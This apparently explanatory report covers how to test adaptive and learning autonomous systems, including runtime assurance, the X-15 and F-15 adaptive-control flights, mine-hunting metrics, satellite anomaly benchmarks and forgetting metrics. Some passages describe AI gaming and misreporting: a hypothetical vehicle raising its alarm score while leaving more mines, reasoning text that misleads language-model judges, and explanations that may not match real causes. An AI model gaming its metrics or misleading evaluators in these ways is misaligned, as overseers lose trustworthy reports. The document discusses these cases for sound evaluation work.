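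Some filters replace the whole command with the backup's, while others make the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe. The docking study also describes latched filters, which keep the backup in control until a stated condition is met, for instance to give operators time to investigate odd behaviour. A filter must finish its check before the next command, so computing time matters. Engineers can work out the recovery region in advance, or have the onboard computer simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step, which takes more computing.

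*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) moved a similar arrangement from simulation to a laboratory, with drones in place of spacecraft. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered the drones, and the filter used control barrier functions, inequalities that limit how fast a craft may approach the edge of its safe set. The drones tested the filter on physical hardware, which a simulation can leave out, but they could not show how a satellite's own thrusters and cameras would behave in orbit. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the method than for any particular spacecraft.

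The monitor also relies on sensors and a model. If sediment hides the wall from the sonar, the learned controller and the monitor may both be wrong at once. Running the monitor on a separate computer does not help if it uses the same bad reading. Testers should therefore feed the monitor false and missing data. They should also trigger the backup from the edge of the recovery region, where it has the least room for error, and not only from positions well inside it.

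A vehicle can also stay safe and still find no mines. Runtime assurance suits collision avoidance because distance and speed are measurable. No onboard sensor can detect that the classifier has missed a mine, so the monitor has no signal to trigger a switch to the backup. An overcautious monitor can also ruin the mission. If the backup takes control 30 times in a two-hour search and each recovery lasts three minutes, only 30 minutes remain for searching. Trial reports should give the number and length of these interventions alongside the safety results.

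### The X-15-3 accident

Aviation has the longest flight record of controllers that adapt, and that record includes a death. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. Only the third airframe, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted the gains that determine how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given error. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the controller raised the gains until signs of instability appeared and then reduced them.

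Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight of 15 November 1967 in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's power supply for almost three minutes, during which the pilot, Major Michael Adams, had no reliable control. The aircraft entered a spin, came out of it after three turns and went into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up.

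The MH-96 controller had a maximum gain, and the pilot could switch it off, but neither safeguard was enough. Engineers knew that the controller tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain, so the permitted range included settings known to be dangerous. The second safeguard depended on an overloaded pilot remembering to switch the controller off. Barshi and colleagues conclude that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations, whose loads destroyed the aircraft.

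However, adaptation was not the first cause. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) points to failures in the electrical power and instruments as well as the flight control. Managers had not required environmental tests of the onboard experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. A change record that covered only the MH-96 would have missed the experiment, which is a reason to include any equipment that can disturb an adaptive component's power or data.

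Adaptive control regained credibility after the accident. Dydek and colleagues reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and designed a modern controller with a mathematical proof of correctness. The proof depends on a model of the aircraft, so a fault outside the model could still make the controller fail. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System rocket uses concepts from the X-15.

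*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviewed what was then still the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The lack of others is only modestly reassuring, since few crewed vehicles have had such controllers.

### NASA's F-15 flights

In its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, NASA later flew a heavily modified F-15 with neural networks that learned during flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) dates the flights with direct online adaptation to 2006–2008. The networks were tiny by present standards. There was one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and each multiplied between six and ten signals by adjustable weights and added the results. The software could update the weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference between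 the aircraft's response and an ideal model's.

To bound the learning, the engineers capped the size of the networks' weights and set dead zones, so that the networks ignored any error smaller than 120 percent of those seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres without failures. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* describes a further safeguard that resembles runtime assurance. The networks ran on a separate processor, and a limiter in the main flight computers restricted how fast their output could change. If the output exceeded the limits for too long, the system disengaged the adaptation. In the flights his slides cover, this happened only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

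*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which the team froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1, the best, to 10. Their ratings were 2 or 3 without a failure, between 2 and 6 with the failure but no adaptation, and mostly between 2 and 4 with the failure and adaptation. With adaptation, however, one pilot twice gave a 7 for fine control in roll, because his corrections and the aircraft's responses had started to produce an oscillation.

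The team traced the problem to one of the weights in the pitch network. A calculation with the recorded values confirmed that a weight in the roll network could have cancelled its effect. But that weight hardly changed, because even during the oscillation the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, the bound that kept the network from learning from trivial errors. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest a smaller dead zone, but warn that it would make the system more sensitive. Because a tighter bound is not always safer, testers should try the system with different bounds.

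The pilots were learning too. With the stabilator frozen and no network engaged, one pilot's ratings for the two parts of the task improved from 6 and 5 on his first attempt to 3 and 3 on a later date. If the team had switched the networks on for the later attempt, the networks might have received credit for the improvement. A trial that compares an adaptive system with a fixed one needs to vary the order in which people use the two systems, or give people enough practice beforehand.

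To make the aircraft less stable in a second experiment, the team changed how the small wings near its nose moved. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is how much extra lag, in degrees, the controls can tolerate before they become unstable.

| Setting of the destabilising gain | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
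|---|---|---|
| −0.50 (mildest) | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 (most severe flown with adaptation) | 17.4° | 46.3° |

The networks made almost no difference when the aircraft was close to normal and a large difference when it was in trouble, as the designers wanted. But the weights did not clearly settle, and they kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the most severe setting. As a result, the aircraft followed the ideal model more closely, but its stability margin at high frequencies shrank. The learning rule had no measurement of stability, so it could use up the margin while improving the match.

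Bosworth could calculate the margins only by holding the weights at their average over the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons with weights from other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable, but the margins still describe an averaged version of a controller that was changing. In 2009 NASA began a follow-on project to develop simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify more thoroughly.

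### Online reinforcement learning on a Cessna

Researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology went further, testing a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, that started each trial with no information about the aircraft. For about the first 20 seconds, the controller moved the control surfaces in a preset way and estimated how the aircraft responded. It then used reinforcement learning to learn to follow commands to pitch or roll at a given rate. In its continuous mode, it updated its model of the aircraft 1,000 times a second and its control policy more slowly.

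*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits on the experiment. The controller steered in one axis at a time, in airspace the team chose with the pilots and within the conditions for which the equipment was certified. A computer gave the commands, so the trials did not examine how a pilot and the controller would adapt to each other. After each trial, the team reset everything the controller had learned, which stopped errors from accumulating but left long-term learning untested.

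*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023, of which 29 met the design specifications. Five of the seven failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller stopped learning after a fixed period. In one, it had got the direction of an effect wrong and issued inverted commands. Results improved in the later trials, which used continuous learning, but the team was also gaining experience and adjusting the procedure, so the two periods can't be fairly compared. The criterion for success was also loose, since a trial with an oscillating response could pass.

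The team had written 15 requirements and tested 11. The four it left out were resistance to turbulence and wind, quality of response, handling qualities and tolerance of an engine failure. Omitting them is reasonable for a first demonstration, but recovery from failures is the main reason for wanting such a controller. Konatala and colleagues also note that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight control system for national airspace.

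The controller passed both trials in which the pilots extended the flaps fully, to 40 degrees, before switching it on, although it oscillated slightly. In six other trials, the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning. It passed the four in which they lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps to 15 degrees, but failed the two in which they then extended the flaps to 40. Those two trials also involved more successive changes, so the flap angle may not be the only cause. Even so, this is the most useful result for testers, because a team that tested each flap setting separately would have recorded only passes.

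## Defining success and choosing metrics for the mission

A stricter criterion for success would have changed the results of the Cessna trials even if the aircraft had flown the same way. Every test result depends on how testers define success. Defining it is fairly easy for a single function, such as labelling a sonar contact, and much harder for a whole mission.

### Why success is hard to define

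A commander can often choose between several sound plans, so testers can't always mark a plan right or wrong as they would a label. A mine-hunting vehicle might search the rocky end of a channel first because it takes longest, or leave it until last because ships can steer around it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two staffs put the same problem to an AI planning system and receive different options, although neither staff has made an error. A tester who scored both plans against one model answer would fail at least one of them unfairly. Experts can't always settle the matter either, because they sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a new situation, as *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) notes.

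The result of a mission may also become known long after the decisions that led to it. A navy may not know for weeks whether it cleared a channel, since some mines let several ships pass before they detonate. Porter and colleagues point out that early decisions can matter most because they open or close later options, but that their effect on the final result is the hardest to detect statistically. They recommend intermediate measures, much as American football tracks the yards gained on each play as well as the final score. In a mine search, the crew could record the share of contacts resolved by the halfway point. In 2020, Porter and colleagues knew of no concerted effort in the Department of Defense to create such measures.

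The opponent also reacts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that "the adversary always gets a vote". Once an enemy learns what the vehicle ignores, the detection rate from last year's trials no longer applies. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest comparing how fast an enemy can find a weakness with how fast the system's owners can correct it.

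Goals conflict too, and some of the conflicts have no technical solution. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), gives the example of a radar that detects vehicles by their motion. Fast vehicles stand out, so if the radar misses them, engineers should be able to fix it. Slow vehicles look much like objects moving in the wind. Raising the detection threshold removes false alarms but also misses real vehicles, so somebody has to decide which balance of the two errors is better for the mission. A parked vehicle may be impossible to tell from its background with that sensor. Testers need to know which of these cases applies before they blame the software.

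A good result can follow a bad decision. Suppose the underwater vehicle skips its second pass over a contact that, on the available evidence, has a 10% chance of being a mine. Nine times in ten the contact is harmless, so a tester who watched three such decisions would have a 73% chance of seeing no harm from any of them. Porter and colleagues note that the best decision available can also end in failure, for instance because the system carried it out badly.

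### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is the part of a software test that decides whether a result is correct. For many programs, there is no easy, independent way to know the right answer, which is called the oracle problem. Mughal (2026) explains both terms in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* and draws on an earlier survey by Barr and colleagues, which showed how often testers lack a strong oracle.

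Testers can check the classifier's labels against ground truth, because the team that laid a dummy mine knows what the label should be. Ground truth is not enough to judge a decision to skip a contact, because the right decision also depends on the battery charge, the time left and the risk that the commander accepts. Adaptation makes evaluation harder. In an example from the 2026 paper on command and control, a system reorders a commander's priorities. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and the new list would look the same in both cases.

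Testers can often build a partial oracle by writing rules that every acceptable run must satisfy, such as never labelling a contact harmless on the basis of one blurred image. They can also compare outputs for related inputs, a technique called metamorphic testing. If a sonar image and its mirror image get different labels, at least one label is wrong, and the tester does not need to know which. These checks find errors easily, but passing them proves little, because a classifier that labelled everything harmless would always pass the mirror test.

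A newer option is to have a language model grade the record of a system's steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reports that these judges are easy to mislead. In one study, changing an AI agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The paper recommends them for exploration and for sorting cases, but not for certification.

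An oracle can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that test runs rely on the oracle without checking it, so its faults go unnoticed. It proposes inserting faults on purpose to see whether anyone notices. On a mine range, someone could swap ten labels in the results file before scoring and check that the score falls by the right amount. The paper also warns that an oracle can return the correct answer and still alter the system's state, which is a serious risk with a system that learns. If the range team loads the positions of the dummy mines into the vehicle so that it can score itself, those positions may enter its contact map, and the next trial would then test a changed system.

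Even a faultless test oracle only checks whether a system's behaviour matches its specification. People who understand the mission have to judge whether the specification is, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) puts it, what the world requires.

### Judging how a system reached its decision

When testers have no reference answer, they can examine how the system reached its own. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection. Suppose the mine-hunting vehicle passes a real mine without reporting it. The sonar processing may have mistaken the echo for a rock, a fault of perception. The vehicle may have perceived the object correctly but matched it to an oil drum on its old map, a fault of reasoning. Or it may have rated the object as a probable mine but skipped the second pass to save a few minutes, a fault of selection. The mission score is the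 same in all three cases, but the first calls for better training images, the second for a change to the map and the third for a different weighting of time against risk.

To tell these cases apart, testers need to record the vehicle's estimate of its surroundings at each moment and compare it with what was really there. Sparrow and colleagues call this estimate the world model. An accurate world model can still lack information needed for a decision. For example, a car that measures only wheel grip may brake badly on ice because it has no thermometer to detect the cold. If testers find such a gap early, engineers may still have time to add a sensor.

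The paper applied this analysis to a fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber test vehicle, before investigators had reported. The car apparently detected the pedestrian but did not avoid her. It might have taken her for a harmless object, misjudged her position, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because the system produced too many false alarms to be trusted to brake on its own. Nobody could tell from the outcome alone which of these had happened.

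Sparrow and colleagues conclude that mission results and closed-box tests can't show that a complex system makes decisions dependably, because there are too many possible situations to sample. Their alternative also has limits. They concede that some AI designs don't cleanly separate perception, reasoning and selection, and that a machine's internal data may look nothing like a human's picture of the scene. They also found no theory for judging the quality of decisions in general, rather than in one particular scenario.

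Porter and colleagues, also at IDA, start from how armed forces judge people. Instructors who certify officers in tactics ask a student to explain a questionable decision, because the student's reasons predict future decisions better than one result does. Experts could similarly examine a machine's reasons. But a machine's written explanation may not match what caused its behaviour, and the language-model judges show how far persuasive text can mislead an assessor. A model of the decision process that correctly predicts what the system does in new trials is better evidence than an explanation that only sounds sensible.

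### From the mission's purpose to a metric

A test team can work from the mission to its metrics in five steps.

1. State the purpose without mentioning the equipment. For the mine search, it might be that supply ships can use the channel by noon on Thursday at a risk the commander has accepted.
2. Derive measures of effectiveness from the purpose. Here they are the hours until the channel opens and the number of mines that remain in it.
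3. Link them to measures of performance. Let n be the number of mines, s the area in square kilometres, p the share of mines the detector finds, f its false alarms per square kilometre and t the hours needed to check one contact. The checks then take t(fs + pn) hours on average and leave (1 − p)n mines.
4. Set unacceptable outcomes separately, as limits that no good average can offset. A classifier that finds every mine of nine types and none of a tenth scores 90% if the types are equally common, so the team might require at least 70% for each type.
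5. Check the link with data. Run complete searches, measure both the technical scores and the mission results, and see whether the formula predicted them. If strong currents make each check take 45 minutes when the planners assumed 15, the formula needs a new value before anyone uses it to choose a detector.

The fourth step needs people who know the mission. The paper on command and control describes a hypothetical system that moves units around a battlefield. One order sends a maintenance unit to another support area. A second order moves the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both orders reassign one unit, so a test designer might put them in the same category and sample only the first. A limit on moving protective units before an attack would make the designer treat them differently.

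In *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sorts tests into four levels: the model alone, the model inside the system, the people who use the system, and realistic missions against realistic adversaries. The link in the third step has to hold at all four levels. A detector may score well on recorded images but lose accuracy when the vehicle's motion blurs the sonar, and a crew that distrusts the detector's alarms may check every contact twice.

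*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, similarly finds that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. Because this is a possibility rather than a rule, each programme has to check the correlation for its own system. The paper recommends that programme offices, testers and operators begin discussing metrics early and keep revising them together.

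At the report's launch, its author, Josh Wallin, described a dogfighting program developed by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that handily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the program flew a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, the pilots switched it off in response to many of the new manoeuvres that had excited its developers, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Victories in the simulator were a poor guide to success in the aircraft, where the program also had to behave in a way that a safety pilot would tolerate. An aircraft without a pilot would not face that limit, but it would still have to fly near people who need to predict what it will do.

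Programmes set their metrics early. In the US Air Force, the programme office writes the thresholds and evaluation criteria into a master plan for testing, according to the National Academies committee. Operators who first see the system at its operational test therefore have little chance to change these measures.

### A mine search with two detectors

The same technical scores can support opposite choices. In an invented example, a navy has to search 50 square kilometres that contain 10 mines, and its crew needs 15 minutes to check each contact. Detector A finds 95% of the mines and raises 2 false alarms per square kilometre. Detector B finds 85% and raises 0.2 per square kilometre.

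| Average result | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mines detected | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Contacts to check | 109.5 | 18.5 |
| Time to check them | 27.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Mines missed | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If ships must pass in 12 hours, B is the better choice. The crew finishes B's list with time to spare and leaves 1.5 mines on average. In the same 12 hours, it could check only 48 of A's contacts. If it checked them in random order, it would find about 4.2 mines and leave 5.8. A is the better choice only if the crew has more than about 24.5 hours.

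If the navy has no deadline and wants the least remaining risk, it should choose A. The averages understate the difference between the detectors. If detections are independent, the chance that at least one mine remains is about 40% with A and 80% with B. Both risks are high for the first ship through, so a navy might send a second vehicle with a different sensor whichever detector it chose.

The choice changes again if A and B are the same classifier at two alarm thresholds, because the crew could then check the contacts with the highest scores first. It would finish B's list after 4.6 hours. The remaining 91 contacts on A's list would take almost 23 more hours and yield one more mine on average. A commander can judge whether that is worth the time, but not from detection rates of 95% and 85% alone.

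The results also depend on how common mines are. Porter and colleagues imagine a system that tells advancing troops whether a route contains mines. In tests on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones, it correctly identifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones, or 97% overall. If only one real route in ten has mines, an alarm is correct 69% of the time, and if one in a hundred has them, 17%. The overall share of correct answers would still be about 95% in both cases, so that figure alone would not show the change. Testers may use as many mined routes as they like if they correct for the real proportion afterwards. If the real proportion is unknown, they can give results for a range of values.

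### What satellite operators asked for

Satellite operators face the same trade-off. A satellite sends down telemetry, a continuous record of its temperatures, voltages and other measurements, which software can search for signs of a fault. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for such software that the agency's spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists designed together. The test uses a total of 17.5 years of real telemetry from two missions, in which the team marked the unusual events by hand.

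The engineers' first priority was to find anomalies with few false alarms, since each false alarm takes effort to resolve and too many make operators stop using the tool. Their second was to identify the affected subsystems and channels (a channel is one stream of measurements). After that, they wanted one alarm per anomaly instead of repeats, good timing, and a correct estimate of how long the anomaly lasted. Evaluators compare two detectors on the first priority and move to the next only if the detectors tie, so nobody has to decide how many repeated alarms are as bad as one false alarm.

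Common scores missed several of these needs. Some count every moment of telemetry separately, so a long anomaly weighs more than a short one, though a short one may be more serious and harder for a person to spot. Counting whole events avoids this but has a worse flaw. Imagine a detector that raises the alarm at the start and never stops. Its single alarm overlaps every anomaly, and no separate alarm falls in a quiet period, so it gets perfect precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The benchmark therefore multiplies precision by the share of normal time in which the detector stayed silent:

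corrected precision = (true detections ÷ all detections) × (silent normal time ÷ all normal time)

The detector that always sounds the alarm scores zero because its second factor is zero. Several established scores reward the earliest possible warning, but the engineers said they may take a warning for a false alarm if they cannot soon confirm it. The benchmark therefore penalizes early alarms much more steeply than moderately late ones.

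The main score combines corrected precision P with recall R, the share of events detected:

F = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

A value of β below 1 gives precision more weight, and the team chose 0.5. On six channels of the first mission, a detector called Telemanom found 89% of the events, but its precision was only 0.148 and its F0.5 score was 0.178. A pruned version that discarded doubtful alarms found 42% of the events with a precision of 0.999, and its F0.5 score was 0.786. The pruned version is clearly better for engineers who spend much of their day on false alarms, but an operator who could lose the satellite by missing one fault might prefer the original.

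The benchmark also showed that its main score can hide a detector's failure to tell anomalies from planned events. In the second mission, 613 of the marked events were planned ones, such as manoeuvres and resets, which look unusual but need no response. Only 31 were anomalies. One simple detector scored 0.949 on a small set of channels, mostly by finding planned events. When Kotowski and colleagues scored anomalies alone, no algorithm could accurately distinguish nine anomalies from the planned events around them.

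These metrics come from a civilian agency and don't account for anyone trying to hide a fault. A military operator that expects jamming or sabotage could use the same method, but would have to ask its own engineers for their priorities.

### Tailored metrics and comparability

A metric that fits one mission may be useless for another. With β at 0.5, detector A from the mine search scores about 0.11 and B about 0.51, and B scores higher until β reaches about 8.7. A navy that adopted the satellite score without changing β would choose B even when it had no deadline and wanted to leave the fewest mines.

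If every programme designs its own metrics, however, nobody can tell which detector is better, and a developer can pick the metric on which its product scores best. A tailored metric can become a common one, as happened with the satellite benchmark. According to *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026), the European Space Agency ranked the entrants to an open competition by the corrected score.

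Using the same metric does not guarantee a fair comparison. Kotowski and colleagues trained each detector on the first half of a mission and tested it on the second. With all channels included, their best scores were 0.061 and 0.241 for the two missions. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retrained their detector every month on the previous month's telemetry and scored 0.700 and 0.698. They acknowledge that these results are not directly comparable with those of Kotowski and colleagues. They also chose a different kind of model for each mission after studying the statistics of the complete records, which an operator in the second month of a mission would not have.

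The two detectors have almost equal scores but behave quite differently. On the first mission, the detector found 41% of the events and raised an alarm during about 2% of normal time. On the second, it found 62% and raised an alarm during about 20%. An operator might accept the first and reject the second, which is a reason to report the components along with any combined score. The amount of computation required may also determine which detector is acceptable, especially on board a satellite. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained on labelled examples performed better overall, while simpler ones offered competitive precision with much less computation.

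A sensible compromise is to calculate a small fixed set of metrics for every system and add others specific to its mission. In *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024) propose such a set for anyone who uses their records from a small European satellite. For a system that learns, the most important comparison is usually with its own earlier versions. The regular revision of metrics that CNAS recommends can make that comparison invalid, because results from March and September may no longer measure the same thing. Testers can avoid this problem by storing the raw outputs, such as the score, position and time of every contact, and recalculating old results whenever a metric changes. They should also record why it changed, since a team under pressure may be tempted to drop a metric that its system failed.

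### Raising the score without clearing the channel

Porter and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The problem is especially likely in machine learning because training a model means improving its score on a measure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) warned the Department of Defense that evaluators who mainly reward accuracy on test data that developers have seen may select a model that has memorised those data over one that works in the field.

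This danger mostly ends at delivery for ordinary software, but it continues with online learning because the update rule keeps optimizing the same measure at sea. Suppose the mine-hunting vehicle adjusts its alarm threshold to increase the share of alarms that turn out to be mines. This measure leaves out missed mines, though it seems reasonable and is easy to collect because the crew checks every alarm anyway. With detector A, the share starts at about 9%, and the vehicle can raise it to 100% by flagging only the four most obvious mines. The crew would see the score improve from week to week while the number of mines left in the channel rose from 0.5 to 6, even though no part of the vehicle had malfunctioned.

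Keeping the threshold between 0.40 and 0.60, as described earlier, would limit the damage, but the vehicle would still be learning to pursue the wrong goal. Choosing another single measure may only create a different problem. If the vehicle learned to search as much area per hour as possible, it could favour smooth sand, where it seldom has to stop, and put off searching the rocks, where mines are harder to find.

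As defences, Porter and colleagues recommend that testers measure each aspect of performance in more than one way, vary the test conditions and places, and judge the whole mission as well as its parts. They also recommend telling developers the mission and what counts as success, but not the exact formulas. Withholding the formulas is difficult in a contract, because a company wants to know what it has to achieve before it signs, and the IDA team acknowledges that contractors must be able to accept any solution. Test data also lose their secrecy once a developer has received them, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes, so evaluators need fresh data for the next version.

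For a vehicle that learns at sea, testers need at least one score that the update rule cannot use. The navy could lay a few dummy mines in the search area, keep their positions from the crew and the vehicle, and withhold the results from the learning process. If the share of alarms that are correct rises while the share of dummies found falls, the vehicle is learning to improve its alarm score while getting worse at finding mines. The crew would have to treat each dummy as a real contact until the search was over, which would take time, and the vehicle must not keep the dummies in its memory for the next mission. A few dummies will reveal only a large decline, so the number needed depends on how small a decline the navy wants to detect.

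## Measuring learning and forgetting

Testers can use hidden dummy mines to check whether a vehicle is getting worse at finding mines in its present waters, but they learn little about how well it would perform in a channel it left months ago and may have to search again. They also can't tell from a single score whether a vehicle is improving or getting worse. Two vehicles that each find 85% of the dummies in June would get the same score, even if one found 70% in April and is still improving while the other found 95% in April and is getting worse.

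To describe a system that learns, testers need at least five measurements:

- **Adaptation speed:** how much time or data the system needs to reach a useful score in new conditions.
- **Loss while adapting:** how many extra errors it makes before it gets there.
- **Retention:** how much of its earlier ability remains afterwards.
- **Benefit to new tasks:** how far earlier learning helps in conditions the system has not yet met.
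- **Variation between runs:** how much the results differ when the same system learns again, or meets the same conditions in another order.

### The score table

Testers can calculate both retention and benefit to new tasks from a table of scores that *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defined for image classifiers. The system learns in one condition at a time, and after each stage the testers score it in all the conditions. The entry R(i, j) is the score on condition j after stage i.

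In this invented example, the mine-hunting vehicle's classifier learns in open water, then in an estuary, then in coastal water full of marine life. Each score is the share of contacts it labels correctly.

| Tested after | Open water | Estuary | Coastal water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Stage 1, open water | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Stage 2, estuary | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
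| Stage 3, coastal water | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A navy that tested the vehicle only where it had just been working would see scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91 and notice nothing wrong. The last row shows a final average of 0.82 and an 18-point drop in the open-water score.

Backward transfer summarises such changes. For T conditions, it is the average, over all conditions but the last, of the final score minus the score just after the system learned that condition:

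BWT = [1 ÷ (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

Here the score is [(0.72 − 0.90) + (0.84 − 0.88)] ÷ 2, or −0.11. A negative score means forgetting. The formula omits the last condition because no later learning could have made the vehicle forget it. A vehicle that gained 10 points in one condition and lost 32 in the other would also score −0.11, so testers should report the largest single loss as well.

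Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps the system with new conditions. It is the average gain in score on the conditions after the first, measured from before any learning to just before the system learns each condition. In the example, it is [(0.58 − 0.50) + (0.53 − 0.45)] ÷ 2, or 0.08.

Other researchers use the same names for different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software, defines forward transfer as the average score on all conditions the system has not yet learned, without subtracting the starting score. With this formula, the same table gives 0.53. This score cannot be negative, so almost any system would meet a contract that asked only for "positive forward transfer". Test plans should therefore state the formula they use.

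Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also showed how strongly forgetting depends on the order of the data. They trained a network on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated to a different angle. After five passes through the data, the network scored 0.89 when the tasks were shuffled together and 0.43 when they came one after another.

### Speed and losses during adaptation

A table with one row per stage doesn't show how the vehicle's score rose from 0.58 to 0.88 in the estuary. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, which adds rows and turns each column into a learning curve. If the score rises in a straight line over 200 contacts, it averages 0.15 below its final level, and the vehicle makes about 30 more errors than one that started at 0.88. A vehicle that improves in the same way over only 50 contacts makes seven or eight more errors, but would have the same entry in the original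 table.

Frequent tests can also detect when a system loses an old ability during learning and regains it before the stage ends, which researchers call the stability gap. The later recovery would not help a commander whose vehicle, during the gap, met a type of mine it had previously learned to detect.

When engineers retrain a model ashore, how quickly it adapts depends on the organisation as well as the software. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring the time, money and data needed to acquire a new skill, and checking that old skills remain. A developer can make a system look quick to learn by spending more on it than a navy could in wartime. They therefore suggest giving developers a fixed amount of data, a deadline and a budget, then testing the result against a tactic invented by a red team playing the enemy.

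### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2018, partly to find measurements that would work for very different systems. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Working in simulation, five teams built systems for a household robot, a drone, road vehicles, exploration of open terrain and the strategy game StarCraft II. The evaluators alternated blocks of learning with blocks of testing and used five metrics.

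| Metric | Comparison | Value for no loss or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task against the score when the system first learned it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an unlearned task after and before learning another | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a known task after and before learning another | 1 |
| Relative performance | The system against an expert trained on one task only | 1 |
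| Sample efficiency | Its rate of improvement against that expert's | 1 |

The programme treated these values as thresholds for lifelong learning. Of 18 configurations, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer but only three met the threshold for performance maintenance. The systems were much better at using old knowledge on new tasks than at keeping it. The maintenance threshold was strict, since even slight forgetting counted as failure. The paper gives inconsistent totals for all the metrics combined, 52 of 90 and 45 of 85, so the difference between forward transfer and performance maintenance is more useful than the overall success rate.

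Stronger protection of old knowledge did not always improve retention. HRL Laboratories, which built the road-vehicle system, cut the strength of one protective mechanism to a tenth in 15 simulated lifetimes. Average performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, although the change was borderline significant. Performance relative to the single-task expert rose by about 30%, but sample efficiency fell by about half. The team had predicted the improvement because tasks came in short, repeated blocks, where strong protection could preserve poor early solutions.

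A sixth metric was meant to measure whether a system recovered faster from each successive change. It failed because some systems never returned to their old scores, and noise made it hard to tell when others had. A test team that measures recovery time should therefore set a target score and a time limit in advance, and report the runs that never reach the target, because leaving them out would make the system appear to recover faster than it does.

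Baker and colleagues found that comparing a system with a single-task expert was the most robust of their measures. This comparison also makes up for a weakness of retention scores, since a system that does a task poorly can still score well on retention by getting no worse.

### Forgetting in current models and agents

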